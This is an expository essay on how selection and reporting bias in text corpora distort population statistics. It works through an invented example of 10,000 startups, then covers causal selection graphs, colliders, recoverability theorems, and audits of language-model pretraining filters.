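# Recovering population statistics from a text corpus selected on recorded outcomes

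## How recorded outcomes can mislead about a population

Reporting bias is the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it. It matters to anyone who uses text to estimate how common something is, such as a historian counting bankruptcies in old newspapers or an engineer training a computer program on web pages. Statisticians consider it a form of selection bias, which arises when a case's characteristics affect its chance of being included in the data.

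Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, compared how often events appear in text with how often they happen, using Google's counts of short phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. The phrase "won the race" occurs 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, although most races have at least as many losers as winners. "Murdered" is almost four times as common as "breathed". Phrase counts are imprecise evidence, since a hundred articles may describe one race and a loser may "come second", but one of the comparisons includes counts of the actual events. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, yet the web text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

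Gordon and Van Durme attribute this to two habits of writers, who leave out what readers already know and favour what will interest them. They also repeat a story that Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense knowledge, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous. The only people from that time in the database were famous, so even if every entry was true, the database gave the wrong frequency of fame.

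### The population, the corpus and 10,000 firms

A *population* is all the units a question is about, whether or not anyone wrote about them. The units may be people, firms or events. Each has an *outcome*, Y, whose frequency someone wants to know, and a *feature*, X, which divides the units into groups. The *recording indicator*, S, equals 1 if a unit entered the corpus and 0 if it did not. The frequencies among recorded units make up the *corpus distribution*, P(v | S=1), which is the probability that a unit in the corpus has the values v.

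The notation comes from *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014). Its example is a job-training programme whose higher-income participants report their earnings more often, so average reported earnings are higher than the average for all participants. This is *outcome-dependent recording*, in which the probability of recording depends on Y itself. *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (Didelez, Kreiner and Keiding, 2010) defines the equivalent for samples strictly, requiring Y and S to remain dependent whichever other variables are held fixed.

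The distortion is easy to compute for an invented population of 10,000 firms, of which investors fund 5,000 (X=1) and reject 5,000 (X=0). The success rate (the share with Y=1) is 20% for funded firms and 10% for unfunded firms. Writers cover a success with probability 0.5 and a failure with probability 0.05, regardless of funding. The table gives expected counts, with each firm counted once no matter how many articles mention it.

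| | Successes | Failures | True success rate | Successes in corpus | Failures in corpus | Success rate in corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded (5,000) | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20% | 500 | 200 | 71.4% |
| Unfunded (5,000) | 500 | 4,500 | 10% | 250 | 225 | 52.6% |
| All (10,000) | 1,500 | 8,500 | 15% | 750 | 425 | 63.8% |

Someone who had only the corpus would estimate a success rate of 71.4% (500 of 700) for funded firms and 52.6% (250 of 475) for unfunded firms. A funded firm's actual odds of success are 1 to 4. Writers are ten times as likely to cover a success as a failure, so the odds in the corpus become 10 to 4, meaning 10 in 14 of the funded firms covered succeeded. For unfunded firms, odds of 1 to 9 become 10 to 9.

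Subtracting a constant would not correct this. From the population to the corpus, the gap between the two groups' success rates widens from 10 percentage points to about 19, while the ratio of the funded firms' rate to the other firms' rate falls from 2 to 1.36. Funded firms are also overrepresented because they succeed more often. They make up 60% of the corpus but only half of the population, even though no writer took funding into account.

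The ratio of ten to one is an assumption, but its direction is realistic. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, pointed out that the organisations available for study at any time are the survivors of a process that has eliminated a large fraction of the population, and that books and the business press concentrate on the successful ones. Qu (2026), in *From Ideas to Actions*, reports that a usable public record existed for 269 of 390 startups that succeeded (69%) and 232 of 942 that failed (25%), where success means reaching a milestone such as a stock-market listing, an acquisition or a late funding round.

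Successful firms were a little under three times as likely as unsuccessful ones to have a usable record, which raised the success rate from 29% among all 1,332 firms to 54% among those with such a record. All 1,332 had left enough information for Qu to label their outcomes. The comparison omits firms that left none, so the ratio is probably higher for startups at large.

### Why more text of the same kind does not help

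A larger corpus reduces *sampling error*, the chance variation that comes from seeing some units and missing others. It does not reduce the error caused by selection, because the same rule determines which units appear at every corpus size. Manski (2003) described how econometricians separate these problems. Statistical inference concerns what researchers can conclude from a limited sample. Selection is a problem of identification, which concerns what they could conclude from a sample of unlimited size.

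In the firms corpus, the overall success rate is 63.8%, with a 95% margin of sampling error of about ±2.7 points. If the population were a hundred times larger and writers kept the same habits, the corpus would hold 117,500 firms and the margin would fall to about ±0.3 points. The estimate would still be 63.8%, though the true rate would still be 15%.

Covering a larger share of the firms also doesn't improve the estimate if the proportions stay the same. If both recording probabilities double, to 1 and 0.1, the corpus contains 1,000 successes and 400 failures among funded firms, so the success rate in the corpus is still 71.4%. Every success in the population is then in the corpus, so further text can improve the estimate only by covering more failures.

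The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an exact formula for the error in 2018, which *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) restates in a review of the field:

corpus mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between a unit's being in the corpus and its outcome; f is the share of the population in the corpus; and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. For the firms, ρ is about 0.50, f is 0.1175 and σ is 0.357, so the formula gives 0.488, the difference between 15% and 63.8%. Random sampling keeps ρ very small, on the order of 1/√N for a population of size N, but ρ can be much larger when people choose what to write about.

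With an error this large, the corpus estimate, based on 1,175 firms, is less accurate than an estimate based on one firm drawn at random from the population. The corpus estimate has a squared error of 0.238. Estimating 100% if the single firm had succeeded and 0% if it had failed would give an expected squared error of 0.1275.

Much weaker correlations cause serious errors when the population is large. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examined a survey of Facebook users that received about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021, it overestimated the share of American adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points compared with official figures. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points. At its worst, the Facebook survey was about as accurate as a simple random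 sample of fewer than 10 people.

Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, found the same pattern in a survey of 60,000 Americans around the 2024 presidential election. The survey's 4,222 Texans gave an estimate of Donald Trump's vote share about as accurate as one from 19 randomly chosen people, and its 88 people from Wyoming gave one as accurate as 17 would. The correlation between being in the survey and voting for Trump averaged only −0.0044. Official counts made it possible to measure the error in both studies, but no such count exists for most things people write about.

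Descriptions can mislead in the same way, because writers leave out what they see no reason to mention. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched the image captions that developers use to train models on images and text together. They estimated that only 0.1% of captions in LAION-2B, a collection of web images with their captions, state a spatial relation such as "left of". People rarely see a reason to mention one, so collecting more of their captions does not raise that share. When annotators described the same images under guidelines that asked for more detail, counting and spatial relations appeared two to three times as often.

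### Causal graphs, d-separation and colliders

Selection distorts some statistics but not others, and to work out which, we need to state which variables affect which. A *causal graph* has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effect. The graph for the firms is X → Y → S, where funding (X) affects success (Y), and success affects whether anyone writes about the firm (S). There is no arrow from X to S because writers ignore funding.

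*d-separation* is the rule for reading from such a graph which variables are independent of each other, given the values of others. To apply it, we trace every path between two variables, following arrows in either direction, and check whether each path is blocked. Three small patterns are enough to decide this for any path.

The firms are an example of a chain. About 14% of funded firms and 9.5% of unfunded ones are in the corpus, so funding (X) and recording (S) are associated. But the corpus includes 50% of successes and 5% of failures whether or not they were funded, so once the outcome (Y) is known, funding gives no further information about recording. Conditioning on Y, which means looking only at firms with the same value of Y, blocks the path from X to S.

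In a fork, the middle variable is a common cause of the other two. Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, gives the example of income, which affects both diet and exercise. Low income contributes to both exercising little and eating less healthily, so the two habits may be associated even if neither causes the other. If income is the only link, the association disappears among people of equal income. Conditioning on the middle variable blocks a fork just as it blocks a chain.

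Conditioning on a *collider* has the opposite effect. A collider is a variable with two causes, such as body weight in Glymour's graph, where arrows from diet and exercise meet. Conditioning on it opens the path between its causes, which is otherwise blocked. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* gives the example of an ear, nose and throat clinic. In a version with invented numbers, 100 of 1,000 people have an ear infection and 100 have a throat infection. The infections are unrelated, so 10 people have both. Everyone with either infection goes to the clinic and nobody else does, which makes 190 patients. Of the 100 patients with an ear infection, 10% have a throat infection. All 90 patients without an ear infection have a throat infection, since otherwise they would not have come. The tutorial *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000) calls this "explaining away",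 meaning that finding one cause makes the other less likely.

Bareinboim and colleagues give the full rule in the supplement to their paper. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider that is in Z, or a collider that is outside Z and has no descendant in Z. (A variable's descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows.) If Z blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given Z.

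Anyone who analyses a corpus is conditioning on S=1, because the corpus contains only recorded units. If two factors each raise the chance of recording, S is a collider, and the corpus will typically show an association between them that the population lacks. Didelez and colleagues describe a medical database that is more likely to include people exposed to some risk, and also people with a disease unrelated to it, so the exposure and the disease appear associated in the database.

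Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Glymour, health workers took tests often because of their jobs, while other people took them mostly when they were badly ill. In the test data, working in health care therefore appeared to protect against severe disease.

Only one arrow points into S in the firms graph, but the clause about descendants still applies because success (Y) has many causes, which makes it a collider, and S is its descendant. Suppose that half of the firms in each group have an experienced founder, and that experience raises the success rate from 10% to 30% for funded firms and from 0% to 20% for unfunded ones. The average success rates are still 20% and 10%, and experience is unrelated to funding in the population. In the corpus, however, 66% of funded firms and 74% of unfunded firms have an experienced founder, so a researcher with only the corpus might wrongly conclude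 that investors avoid experienced founders.

### The corpus as a camera

A *text predictor* is a model that learns from a corpus to predict text. The main examples are pretrained language models, from which developers build chatbots. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes these models in a way that closely fits the problem of recording. It starts from other researchers' earlier thought experiment about a model that predicts the picture from a security camera in a vault. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a screen showing a diamond in front of the lens, a correct prediction of the picture still shows a diamond.

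For a language model, Hubinger and colleagues use "camera" to mean the entire procedure that maps the world to training data. Some of what happens reaches the internet, developers scrape and filter what is there, and software cuts the result into the units that the model processes. In the firms example, S marks which firms end up in the collected data.

On this account, a model cannot recover anything that could not have entered its training data. The failed firms are only partly missing, since 425 of the 8,500 appear in the data. Giving the model some text conditions it on an observation, which is weaker than conditioning on a fact. For example, the opening of an article about a funded startup implies a funded startup that somebody chose to write about, and the success rate among those firms is 71.4%.

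Hubinger and colleagues also argue that a good predictor needs a model of the camera and a model of the world outside the frame, because anything there may later affect what the camera shows. Such a predictor could represent the 20% success rate and the writers' habits separately, though a cruder one might represent only their combined result. Hubinger and colleagues present their view as a belief about large language models and list rival views, including that a model is a loose collection of heuristics.

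Some work on language models as statistical tools sets aside how the text was selected. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) assumes that training data are independent draws from the target population. The paper acknowledges that this is an idealization and that real corpora are "convenience samples with complex selection biases".

### What it means for a statistic to be recoverable

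A population statistic is *recoverable* if the available data and the assumptions in the graph together determine its value. This definition assumes that the corpus distribution is known perfectly, so recoverability does not depend on the amount of data. A statistic is not recoverable if two populations can fit the graph and produce the same corpus distribution but differ in that statistic. Bareinboim and colleagues state this idea as a formal definition and a theorem.

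Such a rival population is easy to build for the firms. It could consist of 10,000 other firms, of which 4,255 are funded successes, 1,702 funded failures, 2,128 unfunded successes and 1,915 unfunded failures. Writers would cover each firm with probability 0.1175, whatever its outcome. The graph permits this because an arrow allows an effect without requiring one. The expected corpus has 500, 200, 250 and 225 firms of the four kinds, as before, but in this population 71.4% of funded firms succeed, the same rate as in the corpus. No analysis of the corpus could establish which of the two populations it came from, so the success rate of funded firms cannot be recovered from it.

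The result would be different if the writers chose firms by funding alone. Suppose they covered funded firms with probability 0.5 and unfunded firms with probability 0.05, whether or not the firms succeeded. Their selection would be just as lopsided, but the success rate within each group would be correct. The corpus would hold 2,500 funded firms, 500 of them successes (20%), and 250 unfunded firms, 25 of them successes (10%). Someone who knew that coverage depended only on funding could rely on these rates. The overall success rate in the corpus would still be wrong, at 19.1% against a true 15%.

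## Drawing the making of documents as a selection process

Whether an analyst can recover a success rate from a corpus depends on what affects recording. A *selection graph* shows the analyst's assumptions about this. It is a causal graph of the population's variables plus a recording indicator S, with an arrow into S from whatever affects recording. To draw one, the analyst chooses the unit, lists the stages at which a unit can drop out, and works out what affects each stage.

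### Choosing the unit

The unit may be a person, an event, a document or a sentence, and the statistic depends on which one is counted. Of the 10,000 firms, 15% succeed. If 5,000 people founded two of these firms each and nobody succeeded twice, then 30% of founders have had a success.

In a corpus the differences are larger, because writers give some units more space than others. Suppose the average successful firm in the corpus gets six articles of 30 sentences each, and the average failed firm gets two articles of ten sentences each.

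| Unit | About successes | About failures | Share about successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 750 | 425 | 63.8% |
| Article | 4,500 | 850 | 84.1% |
| Sentence | 135,000 | 8,500 | 94.1% |

The same problem arises with social media. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019), a guide to errors in research on online behaviour, distinguishes users from the traces they leave, such as posts and likes. Researchers who collect traces without linking them to users cannot treat each trace as an independent report from a different person. Likewise, the 5,350 articles in the table concern only 1,175 firms, so a margin of error based on 5,350 independent observations would be too small.

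The unit also determines what counts as missing. If the question is about articles, the population is every article written, so a firm that nobody wrote about does not count as missing data. A corpus of all those articles would be a complete record of business journalism but still a poor guide to how often firms succeed.

Events need boundaries before anyone can count them. de Brito, Madureira and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing socio-economic climate impacts from text data*, review how researchers use news, social media and reports to measure the damage from floods, droughts and storms. They point out that a long time window for a flood includes delayed and indirect effects, while a short one may capture only the immediate damage. Two teams using different windows could therefore report different losses from the same articles.

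### The stages between an event and a corpus

For a firm to end up in a language model's training data, somebody has to notice it, write about it and publish the result. If the text is on paper, somebody has to digitise it. A crawler, which is a program that downloads web pages, then has to collect it. Developers run filters that discard pages they consider useless or harmful, and finally they remove duplicates. Each of these seven stages gets its own indicator, S₁ to S₇, which equals 1 if the firm is still present after that stage. The probability of recording is the product of the probabilities of passing each stage:

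P(S=1 | v) = P(S₁=1 | v) × P(S₂=1 | S₁=1, v) × … × P(S₇=1 | S₆=1, v)

The firms' recording probabilities, 0.5 for successes and 0.05 for failures, can be broken down in this way. The next table does so with one set of invented stages. For simplicity, all coverage of a firm passes or fails each stage together.

| Stage | Successes left | Failures left | Success rate among firms left |
|---|---|---|---|
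| Population | 1,500 | 8,500 | 15.0% |
| Noticing (S₁) | 1,500 | 3,400 | 30.6% |
| Writing (S₂) | 1,200 | 680 | 63.8% |
| Publishing (S₃) | 1,200 | 680 | 63.8% |
| Digitising (S₄) | 1,200 | 680 | 63.8% |
| Crawling (S₅) | 900 | 510 | 63.8% |
| Filtering (S₆) | 750 | 425 | 63.8% |
| Deduplication (S₇) | 750 | 425 | 63.8% |

Writers notice every success but only 40% of failures. They then write about 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures they notice. These steps favour successes by factors of 2.5 and 4, which multiply to the original factor of ten. Crawling and filtering together remove more than a third of the remaining firms, but they remove successes and failures at the same rate, so they don't bias the estimate further.

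In the graph, the arrow from success to S becomes two arrows, one into noticing (Y → S₁) and one into writing (Y → S₂), and each stage leads to the next (S₁ → S₂ → … → S₇). S is the same as S₇, since a firm that reaches the end has passed every stage. If nothing else affects the stages, the analyst can leave out the intermediate nodes and return to the earlier graph, X → Y → S.

Going through the stages one at a time helps find arrows that the short graph omits. Writers may report funding rounds as news, which would add X → S₂. A famous founder may attract both customers and reporters, so fame would have arrows into Y and S₁. A firm's country may affect both its chance of success and whether a filter for English text keeps its pages.

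Location matters at the early stages too. De Brito and colleagues cite a finding that a disaster in Africa needs 45 times as many deaths as one in Europe for Western media to cover it. Within countries, cities get more coverage than remote areas because more of the media are there.

Analysts can add selection stages of their own. De Brito and colleagues distinguish between what gets written, what a researcher's search retrieves, and what the researcher's labels pick out. A search for "startup failure" would miss an article saying that a company "wound down", so the resulting data would contain fewer failures than the corpus does.

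### What audits of filters have found

The late stages are easier to study than the early ones. Anyone with a copy of the filtering software can run it on a collection of pages and count what it removes, but there is no similar way to count the firms that no one noticed.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites whose creators describe themselves on an "about" page, using one other page from each site. Some filters were meant to select high-quality text and others to select English. One set of quality rules, first used for the language model Gopher, checks features such as length and repetition. It removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% from sites about law.

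Other quality filters score a page by its resemblance to a chosen collection of good text. One that Lucy and colleagues tested imitates the filter for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and favours pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and pages linked from the forum Reddit. When they removed the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, they lost 33% of pages by home inspectors. A corpus filtered this way would misrepresent people's occupations even if everyone were equally likely to own a website.

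One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some pages from outside English-speaking countries were in several languages, and others were in English but contained names that the software took for another language. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, but developers usually apply several in a row, so the combined effect could be larger or smaller.

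In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) found about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people in each of five samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and measured how many of them seven filters removed. A list of sexual words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A quality filter based on pages linked from Reddit removed a larger share of the men's mentions (44.6%) than of the women's (33.1%).

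These filters changed the balance between the sexes only modestly. In the audit, women account for 20.6% of the mentions of Western people before filtering, 20.3% after the word list and 23.9% after the quality filter. Most of the imbalance therefore arose earlier, when people decided whom to write about, or in the audit, which could count only people listed in Wikidata, a database that covers more men than women.

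A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), calculated how often filters flagged sentences, but only among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Among those mentioning Central Americans, the same word list flagged 99.3%, while two classifiers that look for toxic or abusive language flagged 8.1% and 0.4%. Being flagged by any filter is a collider, since each filter's verdict is a cause of it. If the other filters rarely flag a group's sentences, the word list must have flagged nearly all the sentences in the sample, just as every clinic patient without an ear infection had a throat infection. The 99.3% figure is therefore compatible with the list removing only a small share of all sentences about Central Americans.

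Filters can depend on an outcome without any developer intending it. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* reports that classifiers trained to recognise good text also respond to unrelated features such as length, and Lucy and colleagues found that almost every filter that scores pages gave higher scores to longer ones. If failed firms get short notices and successful firms get long profiles, such filters would tend to keep a larger share of the documents about successful firms. If the filters in the table still kept five-sixths of successes but only half of failures, the corpus would contain 750 successes and 255 failures, and its success rate would rise from 63.8% to 74.6%.

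Analysts usually cannot check this for a particular commercial model. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found that most recent developers do not release their filtering code or its results.

### Repeated mentions

So far S has been either 0 or 1, but a corpus may mention one firm a thousand times and another once. Let M be the number of times the corpus mentions a unit, with M = 0 if it never does. In a population of N units, N × P(v) have the values v. Together they receive N × P(v) × E[M | v] mentions, where E[M | v] is the average number for units of that kind. Dividing by the total number of mentions, N × E[M], gives

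share of mentions with values v = P(v) × E[M | v] / E[M]

The frequency in the corpus is therefore proportional to the population frequency times the expected number of mentions, and M acts as a weight. A success has a 0.5 chance of coverage and averages six articles if covered, so its expected number of mentions is 3. For a failure, the expected number is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. The ratio of these two numbers is 30, so the odds of success rise from 15 to 85 in the population to 450 to 85 in the corpus. Successes therefore make up 84.1% of the corpus, the same share found by counting articles.

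Counting each firm once stops extra articles from increasing a firm's weight, but firms with more articles are still more likely to appear in the corpus at all. Suppose a crawler collects half of all articles at random. A firm with six articles has a 98% chance of keeping at least one, while a firm with two has a 75% chance. Successful firms are therefore overrepresented, because they have more articles. The earlier table avoided this problem only by assuming that either all of a firm's articles are kept or none are.

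Deduplication reduces the weights but does not make them equal. It removes copies of an article, but if six reporters each write their own account of an event, all six documents remain. Treating near-copies as duplicates can also remove documents about different events. Bankruptcy notices, for example, often follow a template, so software that compares their wording might keep one firm's notice and discard those of other firms. De Brito and colleagues note that in disaster data it is hard to distinguish a repeated estimate from a new loss or a revised figure.

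### Missing outcomes, false outcomes and invented firms

An article may mention a firm without saying how it fared, which is different from the corpus omitting the firm entirely. If an investor publishes a list of all 5,000 funded firms, a reader knows how many there are even if the corpus gives outcomes for only 700. Without the list, the corpus would contain no sign of the other 4,300.

Survey researchers likewise distinguish people who refuse a whole survey from people who skip a question. Mohan and Pearl (2019), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, represent skipped questions by giving each incomplete variable its own indicator. In their example, a school records every pupil's age and gender, but some pupils do not reveal their weight. The graph contains each pupil's true obesity status, an indicator of whether it is missing, and a third variable for what the researcher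 sees, which is either the true status or a blank. An arrow from obesity to the indicator means that obesity affects whether pupils reveal their weight. (Their indicator equals 1 when a value is missing, whereas S equals 1 when a unit is present.) Which statistics can be recovered despite such gaps depends on what causes the gaps.

A text corpus can have both problems, and its sources may differ in what they leave out. For example, investors' announcements record funding but not outcomes, while a bankruptcy register records outcomes but not funding. Schnell and Kenah (2024), in *Graphical tools for detection and control of selection bias*, point out that graphs with one indicator per variable work poorly when separate samples record different groups of variables. In one of their examples, a representative sample measures only exposure to a risk, a second sample selects people by disease,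 and describing the two samples takes two graphs. For a mixed corpus, giving each source its own recording indicator is clearer.

The recorded outcome may also be false. Suppose that 85 of the 425 failed firms in the corpus sold their remaining assets to a competitor, and that reporters described each sale as a successful exit. The apparent success rate rises from 63.8% to 71.1%, although the corpus contains the same firms. Sen and colleagues call this *measurement error* and distinguish it from *representation error*, which concerns who or what is in the data. In the graph, the recorded outcome becomes a separate variable, Y*, with arrows into it from the true outcome, Y, and from whatever affects accuracy, such as the type of publication.

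A website's accuracy may affect whether it is crawled. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, though crawlers can ignore it. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared these files on reputable news sites and misinformation sites, which they classified using an independent organisation's ratings. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023.

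Crawlers that obey these requests will collect a larger share of their text from unreliable sites, unless developers get enough reliable text from other sources. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues measured permissions rather than the contents of any training corpus, so their results give a reason to draw an arrow from accuracy to crawling but don't show how large the effect is.

Finally, some documents describe firms that never existed, such as the fictional companies in novels and business-school exercises. Forecasts describe events that may not happen, and de Brito and colleagues warn that texts about disasters mix actual damage with expected losses. If the firms corpus also contained 125 imaginary startups, all successful, its success rate would be 67.3%.

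Imaginary firms do not fit the model of selection. They were never in the population, so they have no probability of being recorded. An analyst can give more weight to the kinds of real firm that writers neglect, but someone has to identify and remove the imaginary firms first, because reweighting would leave them in the data.

### When reporting changes

The arrows into S may also change in strength over time. Suppose the next year's 10,000 firms have the same outcomes, but readers have become interested in failure, so writers cover 10% of failed firms instead of 5%. The corpus now contains 850 failures instead of 425, and its success rate falls from 63.8% to 46.9%. A researcher might conclude that business conditions had worsened.

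Climate researchers face this problem on a larger scale. Of the 64 studies that de Brito and colleagues reviewed, 42 measured how prominent a type of damage was in the texts, for example by counting mentions. Because the amount of digitised news and social media has grown, recorded damage can rise even if actual damage has not. Public concern about climate change can have the same effect by making people more likely to write about a flood.

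A common remedy is to divide the number of reports by the total number of documents published in the same period. This corrects for growth in the archive if every subject has grown in proportion, but not for writers becoming more interested in the subject. In the example of the firms, the number of failures in the corpus doubled because of interest alone, and dividing by the volume of all journalism would leave most of that rise.

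de Brito and colleagues also recommend comparing the results with established disaster databases. They advise treating these as points for calibration, since the databases have gaps of their own and even well-observed events may have no agreed death toll. In the graph, time becomes a variable with an arrow into S, and another into Y if the outcomes themselves may be changing. The difficulty is to separate the two effects, and a series of counts from one corpus cannot do it.

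### Another meaning of "selection diagram"

Some researchers call a graph with a recording indicator a *selection diagram*, but the term also has another meaning. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (Hünermund and Bareinboim, 2019) uses both. In its discussion of biased samples, S is a variable with arrows coming in and none going out, as it is here.

The other meaning comes from research on *transportability*, the study of when a finding from one population applies to another. There, a selection diagram contains square nodes, also labelled S. An arrow from each one points to a variable whose causes may work differently, or whose background conditions may differ, in the two populations. Hünermund and Bareinboim give the example of a tutoring programme in the Indian cities of Vadodara and Mumbai. Families in Mumbai were richer on average, so a square node points to family income.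 The researchers assume that any variable without a square node pointing to it arises in the same way in both cities.

The two kinds of node represent different problems, and one diagram may need both. If a corpus covers American startups and the question is about Brazilian ones, the analyst needs a recording indicator because nobody wrote about some of the American firms. The analyst also needs a square node pointing to success because funding may help firms more in one country than in the other. Even a complete record of American firms would not show whether funding has the same effect in Brazil.

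### Why the corpus cannot supply the graph

A researcher cannot learn the graph from the corpus alone. Finding out whether success affects recording requires comparing recorded firms with unrecorded ones, and the corpus contains only recorded firms. This is why the rival population described earlier could produce the same corpus.

Mohan and Pearl make a similar point about missing values. They give two graphs that cannot be told apart using any amount of incomplete data, yet the joint distribution of the variables is recoverable under only one of them. They conclude that, without the graph, no algorithm can decide in general whether a statistic is recoverable.

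Selection also makes some assumptions untestable. Didelez and colleagues describe a study of hearing loss that selects participants by age and by whether they have the condition. They assume in their graph that sex is unrelated to exposure to loud music. The researchers cannot check this directly in their data because they selected participants by hearing loss, which is a collider. Even full data on the population could not distinguish some graphs, such as A → C → B and A ← C ← B, which imply the same independences.

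Graphs therefore rest largely on outside knowledge, although Didelez and colleagues advise testing any implications that the data can contradict. It is mainly the missing arrows that have to be defended, because leaving out an arrow assumes there is no direct effect. Using X → Y → S for the firms, for example, assumes that writers pay no attention to funding once they know the outcome. Interviews with editors might support that assumption, but a newspaper section devoted to funding rounds would be strong evidence against it.

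## Testing what can be recovered from the corpus alone

Once an analyst has drawn a selection graph, one check decides whether the corpus alone is enough to determine a given success rate. Bareinboim and colleagues put the definition of recoverability into symbols. They write P(y | x) for the frequency of an outcome y among units with a feature x, and call it *s-recoverable* if the following holds for every two populations P₁ and P₂ compatible with the graph:

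if P₁(v | S=1) = P₂(v | S=1) > 0, then P₁(y | x) = P₂(y | x)

In other words, populations that would produce the same corpus must also have the same success rates. The *positivity* condition, "> 0", means that every relevant kind of unit has some chance of entering the corpus. If writers never mentioned unfunded firms, the corpus would contain no information about how often those firms succeed.

### The test for a success rate

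Bareinboim and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that P(y | x) is s-recoverable if and only if S is independent of Y given X in the graph. The analyst therefore checks whether X blocks every path between the outcome, Y, and recording, S.

If coverage depends only on funding, the graph is Y ← X → S, and conditioning on funding blocks the only path between Y and S. P(y | x) therefore equals P(y | x, S=1), which is why each group's success rate was correct in the earlier example of such coverage. If coverage depends on success, the graph is X → Y → S. Conditioning on funding cannot block the direct arrow from Y to S, so the test fails.

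The test can also fail when success has no effect on recording. Suppose writers choose firms by location, covering half of those in the capital and 5% of those elsewhere. Investors in the capital back some inexperienced founders, while investors elsewhere back only experienced ones. Of the 5,000 funded firms, 3,000 are in the capital, and 2,000 of these have experienced founders. The other 2,000 funded firms are elsewhere, and all of them have experienced founders. If a quarter of the funded firms with experienced founders succeed and none of the others do, 1,000 funded firms succeed, the usual 20%. The corpus contains 1,500 funded firms from the capital, of which 250 succeeded, and 100 from elsewhere, of which 25 succeeded. Its success rate for funded firms is therefore 17.2%.

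The error comes from the path S ← location → funding ← experience → success. Funding is a collider on this path, so looking only at funded firms opens it. Bareinboim and colleagues give a graph of the same shape and point out that P(y | x) would be recoverable if the graph had no variable affecting both the feature and the outcome (here, experience). Conditioning on location as well as funding blocks the path again, and the corpus then gives the correct rates of 16.7% for the capital and 25% elsewhere. Combining them into one rate requires outside figures on where funded firms are.

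### Two populations with the same corpus

If the test fails, a cleverer formula won't help. Bareinboim and colleagues show this by constructing pairs of populations that no formula could distinguish. Their Lemma 1 gives such a pair for the graph X → Y → S.

In the first population, half of the units have the feature, and half of the units succeed whether or not they have it. Successes enter the corpus with probability α and failures with a different probability β. The success rate in the corpus is then

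½α / (½α + ½β) = α / (α + β)

In the second population, the true success rate is α / (α + β), and recording does not depend on the outcome, which the graph allows. The two populations have the same corpus distribution, but P(y | x) is ½ in the first and α / (α + β) in the second.

Writers usually cover half of successful firms (α = 0.5) and 5% of failed ones (β = 0.05). The first population has 2,500 firms of each of the four kinds, so its expected corpus has 1,250 successes and 125 failures in each funding group, a success rate of 90.9%. In the second population, 90.9% of firms in each funding group succeed, and writers cover 27.5% of firms regardless of outcome. Its expected corpus has the same counts. The rival population in the introduction, where 71.4% of funded firms succeed, was constructed the same way.

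In the supplement to their paper, Bareinboim and colleagues extend the construction to every graph that fails the test. One case is a chain in which success affects recording only through other variables. In their example, each variable in the chain matches the one before it only 60% of the time.

The same kind of chain is easy to build for the firms. Suppose 60% of successful firms and 40% of failed firms have large offices, and writers cover half of the firms with large offices and 5% of the others. The success rate of funded firms in the corpus would then be 25.8% instead of 20%. If writers responded instead to a second signal, related to office size in the same way that office size is related to success, the rate would be 21.1%. Each extra link reduces the error to about a fifth of its previous size, but no finite number of links eliminates it.

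### What "not recoverable" means

When a statistic fails the test, no procedure can recover it from the corpus without further assumptions, because none can give the right value for both populations in Lemma 1.

The corpus figure can still be right despite this result. It is correct in the second of those populations, and nearly correct when success affects recording only through a long chain of weak signals. But the analyst cannot establish this from the corpus and the graph.

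The result also does not rule out using other information. Census figures may supply what is missing. In *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification*, Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues (2026) show that assumptions about the shapes of distributions can identify some causal effects that graphs alone cannot.

The overall frequency of an outcome, P(y), is harder to recover than its frequency within a group. A further result of Bareinboim and colleagues implies that P(y) cannot be recovered from the corpus alone whenever Y is an ancestor of S, meaning that a chain of arrows leads from the outcome to recording. This holds whether writers respond to success itself or to the size of the office.

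P(y) can also be unrecoverable when Y is not an ancestor of S, as in the earlier example where writers choose firms by funding alone and the overall success rate comes out at 19.1%. Because P(y) is not conditioned on any variable, Theorem 1 requires the outcome to be independent of recording. This would hold if, for example, an archivist kept the records of every tenth firm on an alphabetical list, but few text collections are made this way.

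### The direction of the question

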